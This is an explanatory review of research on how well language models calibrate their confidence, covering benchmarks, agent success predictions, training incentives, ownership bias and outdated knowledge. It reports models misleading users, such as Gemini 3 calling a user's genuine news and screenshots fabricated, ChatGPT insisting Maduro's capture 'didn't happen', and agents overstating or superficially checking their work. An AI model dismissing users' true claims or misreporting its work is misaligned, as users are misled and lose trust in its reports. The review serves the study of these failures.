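Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models, although their guesses about lifespans were only slightly more accurate. Their guesses were close enough 54.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for chat models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, while the chat models' was 66.5%. Expected calibration error was 3.7 percentage points for reasoning models and 15.0 for chat models, and the correlation between stated confidence and true probability was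 0.94 and 0.48, respectively. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, was about 80% confident on average, and its confidence barely changed as the questions became harder.

Some models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. Another model checked their explanations and classified about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3, as clearly using specific figures from the tables. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 clearly used such figures in only one of 751 answers, yet its calibration error was 4.0 points, less than half that of the best chat model, GPT-4o. The hard–easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues removed every answer that showed any sign of familiarity with the tables.

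Good calibration on LifeEval did not always carry over to other questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7's calibration error was 39 points on the logic puzzles, nearly ten times its error on LifeEval. Its confidence was accurate when the prompt made the difficulty obvious, as a one-year limit does, but far too high when it needed to notice that its own reasoning had gone wrong. An assistant in a dispute with a user usually needs to check its own reasoning in the same way, since nothing in the question shows which of them made the mistake.

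### A Dunning–Kruger effect in models?

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that weaker models are also the most overconfident. If they are right, developers could reduce overconfidence by building stronger models. They name the pattern after the finding that people who are poor at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests, 24,000 trials in all, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer.

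| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 12.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.2 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.6 points |

The case that more accurate models are better calibrated rests mostly on Kimi K2, whose results look unreliable. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best of four endings to a passage. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the scoring probably failed to recognise many of its answers. Without Kimi K2, only three models remain, and the most accurate of them is not the best calibrated.

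Other figures in the study cannot be right as printed. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with an average of 99.5 can have a standard deviation of at most about 7, but the study gives 16.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gives 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average score allows at most about 35. Ghosh and Panday treat that large spread as evidence that Haiku adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, so this part of their argument has little support.

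Even with sound data, the pattern would be hard to interpret. Three of the four models gave average confidences between 95% and 100%. When confidence is nearly the same for every model, the least accurate one will have the largest excess, whether or not it is any worse at judging its own abilities. The study does add evidence that confidence often doesn't fall when accuracy does. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 88% confident on open-ended trivia and 46% accurate. On HellaSwag it was underconfident, at 74% confidence and 83% accuracy, the only such case among the 16 combinations of model and test.

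### Newer models

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes more recent ones. It put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

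The benchmark's main measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would give a score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Opus 4.6 was 76% accurate and underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating confidence that matched their odds of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored by far the worst, at 0.367 with 55% accuracy, even though it was among the newest models tested. It was badly overconfident on spatial questions and book wording, and slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts.

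Newer Claude models had better Brier scores, which fell from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Part of that improvement comes from accuracy, because the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. The expected calibration error rose from 12.4 points for Opus 4.1 to 14.1 for Opus 4.5, then fell to 6.9 for Opus 4.6.

Much of the underconfidence came from the unknowable questions. Strong models typically stated 25% confidence, as if they were guessing, but were right far more often than that, perhaps because some options looked more plausible than others. The benchmark's only human participant, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 28% of the unknowable questions right. With 50 questions of each kind and one person for comparison, the study can show large differences between models but provides little evidence about how they compare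 with people in general.

The available figures for models released in late 2026 mostly measure whether a model answers or declines, which is a form of behavioural confidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, awards a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered, so when it does not answer correctly, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline.

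That does not prove that Fable 5.2 is overconfident. Under this scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, so even a perfectly calibrated model would give many wrong answers. The test's "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, has the same limitation. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, but a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is close at 8%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so it must have kept its rate low by declining most questions.

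Developers report a similar trade-off in their own models. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower because the additional wrong answers outweighed the additional right ones. This suggests that newer models are not automatically better at declining questions they would get wrong.

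### Predicting whether a task will succeed

An assistant that departs from an instruction in the middle of a task has to judge whether a whole series of steps will lead to the right result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended Kadavath and colleagues' question from whether a model knows an answer to whether it will succeed at a task. They used AI agents, which are models that can repeatedly read files, run commands and look at the results.

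The agents worked on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems in real software projects. A typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files, and automatic tests check whether it works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. After each attempt, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run the tests.

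Kaddour and colleagues collected these estimates at several stages. Before the work began, they showed the estimating copy only the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, they showed it the steps taken so far. Afterwards, they showed it the finished change and asked whether it was correct. In a variant of this last stage, they prompted it to search for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates and the actual success rates.

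| Estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

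After attempting the tasks, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Underestimates were rarer. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%. An agent that went ahead whenever its estimate was at least 70% would therefore have gone ahead with most of its failures.

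The estimates fell as the work went on, and Claude's fell too far. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident, giving an average estimate of 17% when the true rate was 27%. The average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other, so these doubts were little help in identifying failures. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts, by 46 points against 38. Stopping work or calling in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted good attempts about as often as bad ones.

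Seeing the finished work restored the models' confidence but did not improve their judgment. In all three models, estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant with 100 tasks. On a task involving a web browser's dark mode, one model first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on a technical name that it could not look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible solution, but that solution failed.

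Agreement between models was a poor sign of accuracy. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Overconfidence also appeared when a model rated another model's work. In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, Gemini's average confidence was 91% in GPT's solutions and 72% in its own.

These results come from one kind of work, on tasks that the models usually failed. Given the hard–easy effect in single answers, the same agents might be less overconfident, or even underconfident, on tasks they usually complete. The gap between confidence and accuracy on these difficult tasks should therefore not be treated as a fixed correction for every estimate.

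### Looking for bugs, and recalibrating

Asking for bugs lowered all three averages and sometimes uncovered a real problem. One task required a library catalogue to show an additional identifier in its search results. In an ordinary review, the model gave the solution an 85% chance of being correct because the one-line change looked reasonable. When the prompt asked for bugs, the model noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and it gave a 25% chance to the solution, which did fail. Reviews that asked for bugs cost about $0.52 each, compared with about $0.23 for ordinary ones.

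A model's average confidence can fall because it gives lower estimates to bad solutions in particular, which makes its estimates more informative. It can also fall because the model lowers every estimate by a similar amount, which reduces overconfidence when most attempts fail but doesn't help identify which ones failed.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the search had helped the models tell good solutions from bad ones or had only lowered their estimates overall. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful solutions and 12 for failed ones, so the search had only lowered them overall. Gemini's fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The search therefore seems to have helped these two models tell good solutions from bad ones, although neither model's difference is statistically significant.

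*Recalibration*, which adjusts a model's stated confidence to fit its record, can produce a uniform shift without a second review. If an agent has said 80% many times and succeeded in 35% of those cases, a future 80% can be read as 35%. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to the observed rate of success. It reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 42 points to 1, while the search for bugs reduced it only to 30.

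The 1-point figure may be too good. The paper does not report whether the curve was tested on different tasks from those used to fit it, and a curve nearly always fits its own data better than new data. Recalibration also left GPT's AUROC at 0.58, because a curve that always rises cannot change the order of the estimates. With so little discrimination, most of the adjusted estimates would lie close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%. Such estimates would stop an agent from acting on unjustified confidence, but mostly by stopping it from acting at all, and they would rarely identify the attempts in which the agent was right.

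### Predicting a score

Judging solutions only as successes or failures is harsh, because one missing line counts as a complete failure. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents to predict a score. The agents used specialist models published by other researchers to carry out scientific tasks, such as estimating from images how far away galaxies are. The team ran each task many times with different instructions, time limits and language models, for more than 18,000 runs in total.

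To make errors comparable across tasks, the study divides the error in each prediction by the gap between the specialist's score and the score of the language model working alone. In a task about DNA sequences, the specialist scored 0.75 and the language model scored −0.03, a gap of about 0.78. An agent that predicted 0.70 and scored 0.62 would have a scaled error of 0.08 ÷ 0.78, or about +0.10.

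On the three tasks where the specialist was the stronger model, the average error was +0.092 for the largest Qwen model, an open model from Alibaba, and −0.016 for Claude Sonnet 5, which slightly underestimated its results. These errors are small compared with the excess of 34 to 55 points in the programming study, but the figures are not directly comparable. The science agents could run code and, on some tasks, try their methods on labelled examples. The averages also exclude runs that ended without an answer, because those runs received no score. Large errors in opposite directions can also average out to near zero.

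Telling an agent to check its work did not improve its predictions. Even when told not to submit an answer it had not convincingly verified, the agent usually checked only that the answer was in the right format. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two of the models a tool that scored their current answer against the correct one. For the medium-sized Qwen model, the average error fell from +0.093 to +0.002. Users rarely have such a tool, since anyone who had the correct answers would not need the agent, but the result suggests that outside evidence, such as a set of test cases, improves the accuracy of an agent's confidence more than an instruction to be careful does.

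The same study includes a case of too little confidence. In one task, the language model could answer 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions with 97% accuracy on its own, while the specialist model available for the task was only 67% accurate. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and their average accuracy was 69%. On a set of medical questions, the language model alone scored 94% and the specialist scored 42%. Every run relied on the specialist, and the best valid result was 49%. The agents may have assumed that a specialist would be more accurate, or may never have tried answering the questions themselves.

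## Why models trust their own answers over a user's

When an assistant and a user disagree, the assistant has to judge between its own answer and the user's. Experiments suggest that it often favors its own. Part of the cause is training, which rewards a model for committing to an answer before any user has disputed it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that this makes "I don't know" worth no more than a wrong answer. If a model's guess has probability p of being right, its expected scores are

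guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model with no idea of someone's birthday still gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that says "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60. The one that guesses scores about 70 and ranks higher, although it gives about 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an answer with some invented details could still score higher under its grading guide.

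They propose that benchmarks deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" scores zero. This is the formula for the override threshold with G equal to 1 and L equal to t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, though the paper prints 2.

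| Chance of being right | Expected score, usual grading | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |

This is an argument about incentives, not a training experiment. It explains why a model would give answers that are probably wrong, but not why it would keep them after a user objects, because no user objects in these benchmarks. The guessing still matters in a dispute because a model tends to become more confident in an answer once it has given it.

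### Rewards for sounding sure

Human raters also push models toward overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for it in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and added a random confidence score to each. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 0 to 3 out of 10 and the other with 7 to 10, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without any scores.

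Leng and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and compared it with its earlier version on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. Calibration error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. A model that becomes more accurate can become better calibrated even if its confidence stays the same.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the reward model's preference for confident wording. The researchers added requests for a confidence score to some training prompts, then trained two copies of the assistant. One copy was trained with the ordinary reward model, and the other with a reward model taught to prefer high confidence scores on good answers and low ones on bad answers. On a common-sense test, calibration error was 22 percentage points for the first copy and 12 for the second, while accuracy was almost the same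 (77.5% and 77.1%). The preference for confident wording therefore accounted for about 10 points of error in that comparison.

### Predicting answers and maximising reward

Reward-based training could inflate confidence even if raters had no taste for confident wording. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, contrast it with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to predict the answers in a set of examples. Suppose that, for questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model cannot tell which case it is in. Let q be the probability it gives to A. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and the average penalty is lowest when q is 0.6. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is

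0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. A model trained this way should therefore learn to give A every time, with a token probability near 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

Xie and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same data. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning, another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and a third with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and no separate reward model. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

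| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved discrimination and greatly improved calibration. The reward-based methods had much less effect on calibration but did not make it worse. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could show only that further reinforcement learning failed to correct the model's confidence. The claim that reward-based training inflates confidence in the first place rests mainly on the theory.

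Inflated confidence can make a threshold less effective. In a further test, Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a set level. When they raised that level from 10% to 90%, the original model went from looking up 25% of questions to 31%, while the fine-tuned one went from 1.6% to 83.5%. Most of the original model's confidence scores were close to 0% or 100%, so few lay between the two levels. If an assistant with similar scores used them to decide when to override its user, a threshold of 90% would allow nearly as many overrides as one of 60%.

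Other comparisons give mixed results on whether supervised fine-tuning improves calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but most of their confidence scores stayed near 100%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced calibration error to about 7 points on one test and 4 on another. However, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration in 112 of 216 combinations of text-generation models, tasks and confidence measures, and improved it in the other 104. Xie and colleagues' theory guarantees good calibration only when the training examples are representative of the questions the model will later get.

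There is better evidence that post-training as a whole harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, average calibration error rose from about 6 points to 19, and to 22 when the researchers also put the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use. Without the chat format, accuracy rose by 3.7 points. The comparison cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of reward-based training, because post-training usually includes both.

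### Confidence and accuracy inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result. Researchers can record the numbers these components produce, called *activations*, and alter them to see how the output changes.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, used this approach to find out what raises stated confidence in two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. If the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They concentrated on cases where the model was much more likely to give a high rating to its own wrong answer than to the right one.

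The difference came mostly from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Cutting fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings. Mostly the same components mattered across different sets of questions, and they responded to whatever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

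Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the activations of ten components while each model rated its confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, calibration error fell from 49 points to 11 in the Qwen model and from 57 to 2 in the Llama model. On MMLU it fell by about a third in Qwen and a little over half in Llama. The answers stayed the same because the adjustment came after them. A uniform drop in ratings could account for much of the improvement, so the models may not have become better at recognising their mistakes.

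Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. They had models attempt each question 50 times and recorded the success rate. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict that rate. In a Qwen model, the prediction explained up to 55% of the variation in success on new questions. They took the activations from before the model began its answer, and the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

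A second weighted sum predicted the confidence that the model stated. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. A change in activations that makes the model state higher confidence therefore has almost no effect on the estimate of its accuracy.

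The prompt also affected how closely the directions for confidence and accuracy aligned. In a related analysis, their similarity was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were largely opposite. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

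To correct this, they read the model's internal estimate of its accuracy on each question, then adjusted its activations in a separate run until its stated confidence matched that estimate. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 15 points to 4 in a Llama model, from 35 to 3 in a Mistral model and from 36 to 11 in a Qwen model. Because the adjustment varied by question, it could lower confidence on hard problems and raise it on easy ones. However, it was based on average success over 50 attempts, so it indicates which problems a model tends to get wrong but not whether a particular attempt has failed.

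Neither study tested whether changing a model's stated confidence also changes how it responds to an objection. Both used models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, found a similar separation without examining their internals. For five of the six, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so ratings depended more on the model than on the answer.

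### The same answer from the assistant and from the user

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer, either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message. The model then rated the answer as a percentage, with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", or through P(True). They repeated this for every option, so the answers attributed to the assistant included many that it would not have chosen.

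The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. It varied widely between models. With phrases, it was 46 points for the larger Qwen model but less than 3 for the larger Llama model. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8 points with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with phrases. An 18-point increase would raise a model's confidence in an answer from 60% to 78%, enough to pass a 75% override threshold without any new evidence.

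Models also rated wrong answers higher when they came from the assistant, in some cases as high as 60%, compared with near 0% when the same answers came from the user. This may explain some of the overconfidence in the HaluEval test described earlier, in which Michael and colleagues told each model that the supplied answers were its own.

A model could have good reason to trust its own answers more, since it normally gives the answer it considers most likely. That reason doesn't apply in the multiple-choice experiment, because the researchers picked the answers. The difference in confidence remained on open-ended school mathematics problems, where it averaged between 10 and 20 points. Calibration on these problems was also worse when the answer was presented as the assistant's, though it should have been better if the extra confidence reflected real knowledge. A small part of the effect may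 come from wording, since the prompt for percentages referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

The user in this experiment never disagreed with the model, so a model could show this *ownership bias* and still give way when challenged. The result therefore may not conflict with sycophancy, even though sycophancy should make a model favour the user's answer. The bias may also depend on the task. In Kaddour and colleagues' small comparison of programming solutions, Gemini was more confident in GPT's work than in its own.

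Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a rating. On MMLU, this reduced calibration error by an average of 10, 18 and 26 points for the three kinds of rating, with no retraining. Models were still considerably overconfident. A model's ratings of the four options should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, compared with 198% to 315% when they came from the assistant. When an assistant and a user disagree, the assistant could present both answers as user input and rate each separately, although the study did not test this.

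### Holding and changing an answer under challenge

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep their answers after receiving advice, which ratings alone do not show. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice from what the prompt described as another language model. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

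When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85% of its answers if they were hidden from it but only 39% if they were visible. The questions and advice were the same in both cases, so seeing its earlier answer was enough to make Gemma much less likely to change it.

The researchers could also calculate how far Gemma's confidence should have moved. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds are 4 to 1 for Gemma's answer and 7 to 3 for the adviser's. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, that Gemma is right, so it should keep its answer but be less sure of it. On such questions, Gemma should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

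When its initial answer was hidden, Gemma switched answers far too readily. Advice that is 50% accurate is no better than a coin toss, so it should never have changed Gemma's answer. But Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for advisers with 60% accuracy and 96% for those with 70%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have.

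Gemma was often too sure of its first answer when that answer was visible. The table shows how many percentage points its final confidence in that answer was above or below the correct level.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

An ordinary chat is closest to the bottom right of the table, since the assistant's earlier answer is still in the conversation when the user disagrees. Gemma still overreacted to the advice there, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence enough to more than offset this. The two errors partly cancel on average, but they can still lead to the wrong decision in a particular dispute.

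This bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma then changed 33% of visible answers and 31% of hidden ones, averaged over all kinds of advice. This agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that the apparent author of an answer affects confidence in it.

Gemma switched so readily that it abandoned many correct answers. The researchers designed the questions so that it would get about 75% right. If it changed 85 of every 100 answers, at least 60 of those it changed must have been right. The adviser was fictitious and opposed right and wrong answers alike, but some of the changes were reasonable given the accuracy the prompt claimed for it. A model that believes its adviser is always right should switch, but switching was not justified when the adviser's claimed accuracy was no better than a coin toss.

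The model made the opposite mistake in an easier task, where it had to choose the even number from a pair. It could do this perfectly, but the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Across all kinds of advice, it changed an average of 75% of these wrong answers and only 9% of its own right ones, so it was rechecking the question, not just copying what it saw. Even so, it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

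Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to keep its own answers when it could see them, and that it overreacted to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep answers it could see, but the researchers could not measure how its confidence changed. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of them was responding to a person. Real users rarely have a stated accuracy rate, and training on human preferences may make a model defer more to them than to another program.

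The results suggest that a user who suspects an assistant of sticking to a wrong answer should ask again in a new conversation, where the first answer is no longer visible. The user should also leave out their own answer, because the assistant may agree with it too easily, which would make its agreement poor evidence that the user was right.

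## Confidence when conditions differ from training

Asking again in a new conversation does not help if a model's information is out of date. If a company replaces its chief executive after a model's training ends, the model can give the old name in every conversation. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases developers trained or tested a model on and those it handles in use. Three forms matter for overrides: facts change after training, users ask kinds of questions that were rare in training and testing, and inputs lack information that the training examples normally included, such as a test result left out of a patient's notes.

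Accuracy tends to fall in all three situations, but confidence may not. A model's confidence depends on cues that accompanied correct answers in training. If the model is asked who runs a company, one cue is how often a person's name appeared beside the company's. Suppose answers with equally strong cues were right 95% of the time. The day after the company changes its chief executive, the question and the cues are the same, so the model is still 95% confident in an answer that is now wrong. To lower its confidence, the model would have to account for how old its information is and how often companies change their chief executives.

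The problem is older than today's assistants. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsens when data differ from the training data, even where models keep some of their accuracy, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Early tests of language models, including Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 study, gave a similar result. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that larger models were better at evaluating their own answers, but calibration was worse on complex and unfamiliar tasks.

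The passage of time is the one shift that affects every assistant, because people can only use a model after it has been trained. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models do steadily worse as the time gap between their training text and the test text widens, and that their performance drops more when the test text is the newer of the two, which is the situation users are in.

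### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day early, in November 2025. The model's training data ran only through 2024, according to Diplo's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, and Storyboard18 reports that it called them fabricated. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes a post in which Karpathy said the model even described supposed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once it was on, the model checked the headlines, confirmed the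 date and apologised.

More articles would hardly have raised the model's confidence in the user's claim about the date. Suppose the model gives the claim a 1% chance of being true and estimates that one in ten people making a false claim would fake an article. An article is then ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true, which raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A second article adds almost nothing, because anyone who fakes one can fake another. The mistake was starting with such a low probability. People normally use models months or years after training, so a model should expect the date to be later than anything in its training data. If it had started at 95%, the first article would have raised its confidence to more than 99%.

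Fabrication is only one way to explain away a true date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user found that the model's reasoning attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user asked about it, the model apologised, then added that April 2025 was "only about a year from now". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a newsletter writer who asked Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent events and found that its reasoning treated the article as a "purely fictional scenario". The model still did the editing, so this was not an override, but the writer could not have spotted the misreading from the edited text alone.

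### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Associated Press had published a report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) by 8:35 a.m. US Eastern time. Shortly before nine, *Wired* asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. They must have looked up the raid, since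 no model could have learned of it in training.

Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, attributes the failure to the models, which remain stuck at the time of their training. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead attributes it to how the system decides when to search. When CJR's researchers put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, although OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Marcus also got a correct answer within hours, and suspected that OpenAI had patched this particular question. Out-of-date training explains the answer ChatGPT gave without searching, but CJR's explanation is needed to account for why it did not search.

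Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing on it. If so, the system checked the claim less because it was surprising, even though surprising claims about current events need more checking.

### Deciding when to search

In both cases a search was enough to correct the error, but a model that searches only when its confidence is low will not check an outdated answer it is confident in. If it searches only when its confidence is below 80%, for example, it will not look up the chief executive whose name it gives with 95% confidence.

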